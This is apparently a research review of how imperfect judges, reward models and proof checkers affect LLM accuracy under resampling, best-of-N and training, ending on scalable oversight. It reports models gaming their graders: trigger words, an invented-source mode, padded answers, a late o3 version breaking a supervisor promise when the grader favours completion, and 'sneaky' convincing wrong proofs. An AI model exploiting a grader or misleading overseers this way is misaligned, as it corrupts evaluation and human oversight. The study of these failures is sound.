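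The system could answer every question by redrawing until the judge accepts an answer, but 41.0 percent of its answers would then be wrong. The error rate would be 1.2 percent on the easy half of the questions and 80.9 percent on the hard half, where the judge raises the odds of a right answer only from 1:19 to 4.5:19. With a single draw, much of the system's reliability came from leaving more than three quarters of the hard questions unanswered.

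Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the cases in between. Let $s = ta + f(1-a)$ be the share of answers to a question that the judge accepts. If draws are independent and the system gives up after $N$ of them, the probability that it gives a right answer is

$$\frac{ta}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

For the mix of easy and hard questions above, this gives:

| Draws allowed | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
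|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 52.5 | 17.3 | 24.8% |
| 4 | 55.7 | 27.2 | 32.8% |
| 10 | 58.3 | 38.2 | 39.6% |
| No limit | 59.0 | 41.0 | 41.0% |

Going from one draw to unlimited draws adds 14 right answers and 31 wrong ones. If a right answer adds one point, the extra draws are worthwhile only when a wrong answer subtracts less than about 0.45 points.

However many draws it allows, the system cannot answer more than 59 percent of the questions correctly. With unlimited draws, accepting every right answer ($t = 1$) would lower the share of wrong answers only from 41.0 to 40.1 percent. Cutting $f$ to 0.02 would lower it to 14.9 percent, and raising the generator's accuracy on hard questions from 5 to 20 percent would lower it to 24.1 percent. The other option is to limit the number of draws, so that the system abstains more often.

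Many judges give a score instead of a verdict. A stricter cut-off then lowers both $t$, the share of right answers accepted, and $f$, the share of wrong answers accepted. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best accuracy from redrawing with ever stricter cut-offs depends on the value that $t/f$ approaches. If the generator gets a question right 5 percent of the time, a final ratio of 4.5 gives an accuracy of 19 percent, and a ratio of 100 gives 84 percent.

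Early gains can't be used to predict that final ratio, because they come from lenient cut-offs. Even if a stricter cut-off never lowers accuracy and accuracy is still rising, the same early results are consistent with a judge that will bring no further gain and with one that will eventually raise accuracy to 100 percent. When Dorner and colleagues applied several judges to the same school mathematics question, accuracy rose at a similar rate with each judge at first and then diverged.

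### Coverage and selection

Coverage is the probability that at least one of $N$ samples is right, which is $1-(1-a)^N$ for a single question. Selection is picking a right sample from among them. On the hard questions above, 100 samples include a right answer 99.4 percent of the time, but drawing samples until the judge accepts one gives a right answer only 19 percent of the time.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, can rise much more than the accuracy of the selected answers. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000. The researchers tried selecting the most common answer, the answer with the highest score from a reward model, and the winner of a vote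 weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

Majority voting had to level off, because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand samples will not become the most common one, though a good judge could still have found it. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer on easier school problems and found that the reasoning was correct in more than 90 percent of them. Even on problems the model solved less than 10 percent of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions, so most right answers were not lucky guesses.

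Coverage grows more slowly than a model's average accuracy suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27 percent success rate per attempt on MATH problems, which would give 96 percent coverage after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar calculated that coverage was actually 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Extra samples seemed to help more in programming, where tests can be used to pick the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. But Brown and colleagues used the same tests to pick programs and to score them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. They also found that 11.3 percent of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program.

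### Tests that miss bugs

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the judge. They then used much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

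Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. Resampling until a program passes cannot raise the accuracy of the programs that pass, so those models could not match GPT-4o by this method with any amount of compute.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program, subtracted points for a wrong program that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models shown, even if computing cost nothing. With high enough penalties, it was best to make no attempts. As in the worked case, easy tasks tend to pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Some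 models could make many more attempts before the harm outweighed the benefit.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If the two models were right 10 and 90 percent of the time and the tests accepted every correct program, about 12 percent of the weaker model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of the stronger model's. Because $f$ can change with the generator, replacing the generator means measuring $f$ again.

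### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ answers and returns the highest-scoring one. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as $N$ grows, its accuracy approaches the same limit as redrawing with ever stricter cut-offs. They also show that redrawing does better for the same average computation. The limit can be lower than the generator's accuracy without a judge.

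Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how choosing among more answers can eventually lower accuracy. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. If there is one right answer and one wrong answer, the right one usually scores higher. With thousands of each, the highest score is more likely to belong to a wrong answer, because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. As the number of answers grows, accuracy therefore rises at first and eventually falls towards zero.

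If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

Suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. The turning point comes at about 23 samples if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, and at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore greatly change the estimate of when to stop sampling.

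Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, in which case drawing more samples can make a wrong answer more likely to score highest. They then tested a rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling once it estimates that more samples would lower accuracy. With a reward model especially prone to this problem, the rule raised accuracy where extra samples did harm, but not where they kept helping. The rule needs no labels, but it fails if the higher distribution consists of wrong answers.

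*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves, without assuming normal distributions, that the loss in quality in the worst case grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $\varepsilon$ is the judge's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary answers. Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, the judge can greatly overrate a rare answer, and best-of-$N$ can then make that answer up to $N$ times as likely as before. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could lower quality by 0.1 with 100 samples and by the entire range with 10,000.

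The alternative to best-of-$N$ caps how much more likely any answer can become, so extra samples cannot push quality below a guaranteed level. On school mathematics with one reward model, best-of-$N$ first gained and then lost accuracy as the number of samples grew, while the alternative kept its gains. The best cap depends on the judge's error, which is often unknown.

Extra samples can make results worse, but they do not always do so. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots, using faulty judges to choose their actions. In one group of tasks, the rate of safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 samples to 70 percent with 75. But across all 60 cases, going from 1 to 75 samples raised the rate from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for a perfect judge.

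### Combining weak judges

Several weak judges can do better than one if they make different mistakes. If three judges each have the rates in the worked case and err independently, acceptance by all three multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $4.5^3$, or about 91. On the hard questions, 17 percent of the accepted answers would then be wrong, compared with 81 percent with one judge.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges. The best of these picked right answers up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst, so a simple average gives bad judges too much weight. Learning better weights usually takes many labelled answers, but Weaver uses labels for only about 1 percent of the questions, mainly to estimate the overall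 share of right answers.

It turns scores into yes-or-no votes, discards low-quality judges and estimates the acceptance rates of the rest from how often they agree. If judges $i$ and $j$ err independently, both accept an answer with probability

$$a\,t_i t_j + (1-a)\,f_i f_j,$$

and judge $i$ accepts one with probability $a\,t_i + (1-a)\,f_i$. Anyone can count these acceptances without knowing which answers are right. Three judges already give six equations for their six unknown rates, and if the judges do better than chance, the equations determine those rates. Weaver finds the rates that best fit all the counts, uses them to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likeliest.

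In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. "Perfect selection" below is the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 was right.

| Question set | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College (college subjects) | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
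| MMLU Pro (harder mixed subjects) | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver closed about 82 percent of the gap between the first answer and perfect selection, leaving 4.2 points. On GPQA Diamond, the remaining gap was 8.9 points. All the sets except MATH-500 are multiple choice, so some of the right answers among the 100 were probably lucky guesses. Weaver was less effective on a set of competition problems for which right answers were very rare.

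Running the 33 judges also takes a lot of computing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing for judging by more than 99 percent.

Iyengar's later test is less encouraging. Among answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the one with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93 percent of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43 percent of the time on GPQA, where using one verdict from a single judge did better. The two studies used different generators and different selections of GPQA questions, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, relying on a combined score without testing it on the questions at hand would be unwise.

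The assumption that judges err independently is also doubtful. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other, so a method that infers accuracy from agreement will overrate them.

### More samples or more verdicts

With a fixed budget, a developer must choose between drawing more answers and judging each one more carefully. Iyengar compared using one verdict per answer with using the majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from a group of eight. On GPQA, using the majority cut the false acceptance rate by a quarter and raised the true acceptance rate by 7 percent. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 points with four answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

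On MATH-500, the extra verdicts changed this share by no more than 0.3 points. They raised the true acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but also raised the false acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, because a majority vote strengthens mistakes that most judges share. With many samples of the same question, extra verdicts help only if they increase $t/f$, which fell slightly here.

When a verdict takes as much compute as a sample, no simple rule for splitting compute between them works well on both MATH-500 and GPQA. One verdict per answer came within 0.1 points of the best possible split on MATH-500 but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA. Nine verdicts per answer fell short by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA. A planning method that estimated the error rates from a small labelled trial came within 0.1 points of the best split on both.

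Adding a judge can lower the success rate when giving no answer counts as a failure. On one set of software issues, an AI agent solved 32.5 percent with a single attempt. With a judge, it solved only 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planner therefore used no judge for one attempt, a judge with a lenient cut-off for two, and a stricter cut-off for four or more.

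The timing and type of verdict matter too. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) applied the judge to uncertain steps within a solution instead of only to finished solutions. This method solved 55.2 percent of MATH problems with an average of 44.8 verdicts, while best-of-$N$ solved 42.4 percent with 64. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that judges that only output a score were more efficient under realistic budgets than judges that write out their reasoning. Some questions can also be given a larger share of the budget than others, but *Give Up to Get More* (2026) shows that this stops helping once the false acceptance rate reaches a certain level.

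### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as judges with a false acceptance rate of zero. The limit on redrawing then disappears, and a low $a$ or $t$ only increases the time needed. A model may need 1,000 attempts on average to prove a theorem, but the proof that passes is correct. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given many attempts at 130 mathematics problems written in Lean, could overtake GPT-4o's single-attempt result.

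When right answers are this rare, even a very small $f$ can make a large share of the accepted answers wrong. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a judge accepts one wrong proof in 1,000, about half the accepted proofs will be wrong. Reducing that share to 1 percent would require a false acceptance rate of about one in 100,000.

In practice, the checker's own code could still contain a bug, and a proof may rely on an added axiom or a step the author left unfinished. Users can guard against these problems by listing the proof's assumptions and running the proof through a second, independent checker.

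A checker also cannot verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 3 and 5 do. It can be written as "for every number $n$, there is a prime $p$ greater than $n$ such that $p+2$ is also prime". If someone leaves out "greater than $n$", $p = 3$ works for every $n$, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that has no bearing on the conjecture.

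Redrawing makes this kind of mistake more likely to be accepted, because a wrongly written statement can be much easier to prove. Suppose a model writes a new formal version of a question at each attempt, and 95 percent of the versions are faithful. If it proves the faithful versions 1 percent of the time and the unfaithful ones 50 percent of the time, about 72 percent of the accepted proofs will be of the wrong statement. A checker that never accepts an invalid proof of a formal statement can therefore still accept proofs that don't answer the original question.

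People can avoid this by reading the statement carefully and fixing it before the model starts searching for a proof. That is easy for the Jacobian counterexample, which only has to satisfy a few short conditions, but much harder for the specification of a large program.

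## Whether training on a judge's verdicts makes answers correct

When a judge only selects among a generator's answers, the generator stays the same, and so do the judge's error rates on those answers. But if developers train the generator by rewarding the answers the judge accepts, it produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. The false acceptance rate $f$ is an average over the generator's wrong answers, so it can rise even if the judge never changes. Developers therefore have to measure $f$ again on the trained generator's answers.

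Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 49 percent are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1 percent are wrong and cite an invented source. The judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the ordinary wrong ones, both at random, and every answer that cites an invented source. In each round, the developers discard the rejected answers and train the model to reproduce the mix that remains.

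| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers the judge accepts | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 88.4% | 82.5% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 95.8% |
| 20 | 85.9% | 91.4% | 100% |
| 40 | 42.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Accuracy rises as long as the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. By the third round of training, nearly all the remaining errors cite an invented source. The judge accepts these errors at a higher rate than right answers, so accuracy starts to fall. Developers who saw only the judge's verdicts would see steady improvement throughout.

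### Random mistakes and learnable ones

In this example, the judge's random mistakes about ordinary wrong answers do no lasting harm, while its consistent mistake about invented sources eventually ruins the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found much the same difference in real training.

Reinforcement learning of this kind usually samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge's mistakes are random, a right answer outscores a wrong one on average by

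$$J = t - f,$$

where $t$ is the true acceptance rate. Flipping 20 percent of a perfect judge's verdicts at random gives $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$ and $J = 0.6$. The model then gets a weaker signal that still points in the right direction. In theory, learning stops when $J$ is zero and goes backwards when it is negative.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, flipping the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. But flipping 30 percent made Llama 3.1 8B collapse, although $J$ was still 0.4.

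Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the judge wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model finished training with 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent under correct rewards. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Ordinary language-model judges have such weaknesses too. After one model was trained against such a judge, 94 percent of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

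Once developers find such tricks, they can train the judge to reject them. In one set of ten runs, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. But when the researchers searched for new tricks, the ones they found still got past the improved judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

### Evidence that a cheap judge can be enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how accurate a judge has to be to train a model well. They trained small Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. The judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The researchers screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them in training. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the results.

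These are some of the scores on hard questions from HealthBench, a set of medical questions. "Agreement" is how often the training judge gave the same verdict on a criterion as the expensive models.

| Training judge | Agreement | Score of trained 8B model | Score of trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
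| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Across all the tasks, models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge averaged within 1 point (out of 100) of those trained with the best judge. Grading with it cost 98.8 percent less than with the expensive models. Models trained with a still cheaper choice of judge fell 2.7 points short on average, and 6.2 points short on one mix of medical questions. In an earlier programming experiment, which Plesner and colleagues also cite, random errors in up to 20 percent of rewards lowered scores by only about 1 point.

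The title is too general. Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive models almost as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but training with it made the models worse, and the researchers could not explain why. They also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well it worked, so someone choosing a judge in advance might get worse results.

The judges' errors were measured on a fixed set of answers, not on the answers the models gave after training. The three expensive models might also share biases with the training judges, so a trained model could exploit a mistake that both make. One warning sign is that answers to the legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the 5,000 limit. The extra text may have been useful, or it may have earned more credit without improving the answers.

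### Judges that credit more and more mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a judge's mistakes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the model's newly credited criteria three stronger models all judged unmet.

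With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

This share is different from the false acceptance rate. It could rise partly because the model had already met most of the criteria it could meet, leaving the judge's mistakes as the main source of new credit. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate check, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still rising at the end.

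The kinds of mistake the judge made hardly changed during training. A common one was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. The model seems to have produced more of the answers that the judge already tended to overrate, as with the invented sources in the example above.

Even training on the better judge's verdicts did not reliably improve answers. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who did not use it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less concise. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a false statement if no criterion covers it.

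Since the panel can be wrong too, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task that can be scored exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features responsible for it. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so the researchers could compute every smallest set of features that guarantees a given decision and score each explanation against these sets.

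In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters was trained for 150 steps. Its true score started at 0.731 and rose to an average of 0.871 in two runs that used the exact score as the reward. When the reward came from a judge that checked only whether the named features were enough to guarantee the decision, and did not penalize extra ones, the judge's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In one example from late in training, the model named eight features when only three mattered.

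A judge that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random mistakes in the verdicts weakened learning, but using a language model as the judge did not. However, the language model only had to identify which features an explanation named.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and settings. The judge that ignored extra features did worse than the exact score in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the size of the harm varied. The experiment shows that reward can rise while quality falls, even when the final measure is undisputed, though only for small models on an artificial task.

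### Training a model to judge

Developers can also reward a model for judging well. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with ordinary training on mathematics. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Both rewards relied on an answer key, so neither came from a flawed judge.

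The table below gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy at judging solutions written by another model.

| Model | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: original | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
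| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. The largest judge-trained model also used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think these models detect their own mistakes earlier. To test this, they inserted errors into partly written solutions and had models continue them. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the original model or the one trained to solve.

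The paper's claim that learning to solve does not improve judging fits the two smaller models better than the largest, a 7B model. Training that model to solve problems improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as training it to judge did.

Training to judge may also improve solving only modestly in absolute terms. When the 1.5B model answered MATH-500 problems by majority vote, it scored 52.2 percent before training, 54.2 percent after training to solve and 55.2 percent after training to judge. Adding the model's own verdicts to the vote raised the score to 56.4 percent after training to judge but lowered it to 53.0 percent after training to solve.

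### A model that learns from its own verdicts

Without an answer key, a model can use its own verdicts as rewards. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Each puzzle has one solution, so the researchers could score the results exactly. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers then trained it to prefer the solutions it had mostly accepted to those it had mostly rejected.

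Training Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts raised its accuracy from 31.0 percent to as much as 44.8 percent. This was about three fifths of the gain from training on correct labels, which raised accuracy to 53.3 percent. Most of the improvement seems to have come from making solutions the model could already produce more likely, as in the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe. Three rounds of training raised single-answer accuracy to 44.1 percent, but the share of puzzles for which at least one of 32 answers was right rose only from 78.0 to 78.8 percent.

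Qi and colleagues also measured the judges' error rates on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, before and after a round of training.

| Model | Right solutions accepted: before / after | Wrong solutions accepted: before / after | $J$: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% / 62% | 42% / 18% | 0.10 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32% / 36% | 30% / 22% | 0.02 / 0.14 |

The false acceptance rate fell for both models, so training on a judge's verdicts does not always make the judge less reliable. In the table, the 1B model was almost as likely to accept a wrong solution as a right one at the start, which may explain why its accuracy rose only from 7.8 percent before training to 8.4 percent after the best version of this method.

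The researchers then let the models revise their solutions using their own criticism. In a sample of 100 solutions, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 right ones wrong. The 1B model corrected about as many solutions as it made wrong, and training on its revisions brought no gain. But the same method raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, close to the 53.6 percent it reached with correct labels.

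Longer training on self-generated rewards can make those rewards less accurate. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, answers were graded against the model's most common answer. The share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80 to 48 percent within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Once most of a model's answers repeat the same mistake, the majority vote rewards that mistake.

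### Errors that are harder to notice

Even when training makes answers more accurate, the remaining errors may be harder to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Three language models acted as the readers and judged each answer with and without its explanation. Their verdicts agreed moderately well with those of 19 students.

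The researchers followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through post-training. Accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points, but the models' explanations became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After Tulu had learned to imitate example answers, its explanations on school mathematics led readers to reject 71.7 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted when they saw the answer alone. After further training on preferences between answers, this fell to 60.2 percent.

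Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong explanations more convincing. Training may instead have removed the errors that were easy to spot and left those that were always hard to spot. Their measure only partly accounts for this, by separating answers that readers judged correctly without an explanation from those they did not.

A more accurate model makes fewer errors to begin with, so the answers that readers accept can still become more reliable, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o with Vicuna-7B.

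A model can also learn to pay attention to the judge itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

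The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. On 14 programming tests, later versions also sided with the grader more on average, though the trend varied by test.

This does not show that o3's ordinary answers became less correct. A model that optimizes for the grader's approval and one that optimizes for doing the task well will behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work, but differently when the grader is wrong and the model can detect the error. Training that strengthens attention to the grader could therefore make the grader's mistakes more harmful later, even if accuracy is still rising.

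### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the differences between the training experiments come from what supplied the reward, how long training lasted, and how independent the final measure was.

| Study | Source of the reward | Length of training | Final measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Language models using a rubric | About 50 to 100 steps | Other language models using the same rubric |
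| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language models using a rubric | At least 450 steps | Other language models, with and without the rubric |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Exact score and flawed versions of it | 150 steps | Exact score |
| Chen and colleagues | Answer key | 1,000 steps | Answer key |
| Qi and colleagues | The model's own verdicts | One to three rounds | Exact solutions |

The favourable result from Chen and colleagues is consistent with the others because their models had no flawed judge to exploit. It supports training models to judge when correct labels are available, which is different from trusting the models' verdicts when there are no such labels.

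The results of the two rubric studies may be compatible because the training runs differed in length. Plesner and colleagues stopped medical training at about step 100, while the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge improved until step 200 and then declined. This comparison is rough because a step used different amounts of data in the two studies. Better judging is unlikely to explain the difference, since Gemma 4 26B agreed with its reference models on 79 percent of criteria and GPT-4o-mini agreed with its panel on 83 percent of medical criteria.

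Arunkumar and colleagues found harm within 150 steps, so even short training can be unsafe. The risk seems to depend on how soon a model finds something that the judge overrates, and a model can easily discover that naming a few extra features earns a higher rating.

It also matters that the final measure is independent. The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B would have looked like a success if it had used only judges with the rubric. Using a stronger model for the final scores may not be enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, with enough training, a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B could learn patterns that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

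On this evidence, training on an imperfect judge's verdicts often makes answers more correct at first. Whether they keep improving depends less on the judge's starting accuracy than on whether the model can learn to produce errors the judge accepts. No study has yet shown how often models learn to do this over long training with realistic judges, because the long studies that used such judges lacked an exact measure of correctness.

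### An experiment that would decide

A better test would use programming tasks with very thorough hidden tests, and a language model that judges programs by reading them. Researchers would train three copies of the same generator. The first would get its rewards from the hidden tests, and the second from the judge. The third would get its rewards from the hidden tests' verdicts with random mistakes added, at rates matching the judge's $t$ and $f$ measured before training.

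Every 25 steps, the researchers would measure $t$ and $f$ on new programs from each copy, and report true accuracy beside the reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend similar measurements at the start and end of training. If the judge also learns during training, the researchers should have it judge a stored set of early programs each time, to separate changes in the judge from changes in the programs. Training should continue well after the reward levels off, and the researchers should do several runs and use more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

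If the copy trained on the judge's verdicts did as well as the copy trained with random mistakes, the judge's overall error rates would be a good guide to its value, and an inexpensive judge would often be enough. If it did worse while its false acceptance rate rose, the model would have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers could then use the point at which $f$ overtook $t$ to identify when further training on those verdicts became harmful.

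## Whether a judge can check a model stronger than itself

In scalable oversight, a person or a weaker model judges a system that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires. The judge often can't solve the problem and compare answers, so each oversight scheme relies on some other property.

In the simplest scheme, a weaker model grades a stronger one. This helps only if the judge accepts the stronger model's right answers at a higher rate than its wrong ones. Another scheme gives a person a critic model that points out flaws. The critic must find and report the serious flaws, and the person must be able to confirm them. In debate, strong models argue for opposite verdicts in front of a weaker judge, which helps if a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Weak-to-strong training fits a strong model to a weaker model's labels. It relies on the strong model already knowing how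 to do the task, so that it learns what the labels are meant to show instead of copying their mistakes.

A generation-verification gap within one model guarantees none of these properties, because oversight depends on how well a judge handles another model's errors.

### Early experiments with people

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable assistant answered questions better than either they or the assistant did alone. *Confirmation Bias* reanalyses earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple scheme, and suggests that people succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

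That strategy can look like oversight without providing any. Suppose a person knows 40 percent of the answers, and a model is right 70 percent of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 82 percent right. But the person catches none of the model's errors on the questions they can't answer, and a better model is likely to make most of its errors on those questions.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how the generator writes. Leike described an experiment at OpenAI in which an "honest" model wrote correct solutions to school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" model wrote convincing wrong ones, and a small judge learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the solutions. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people got worse at judging its solutions. However, the honest model solved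 far fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

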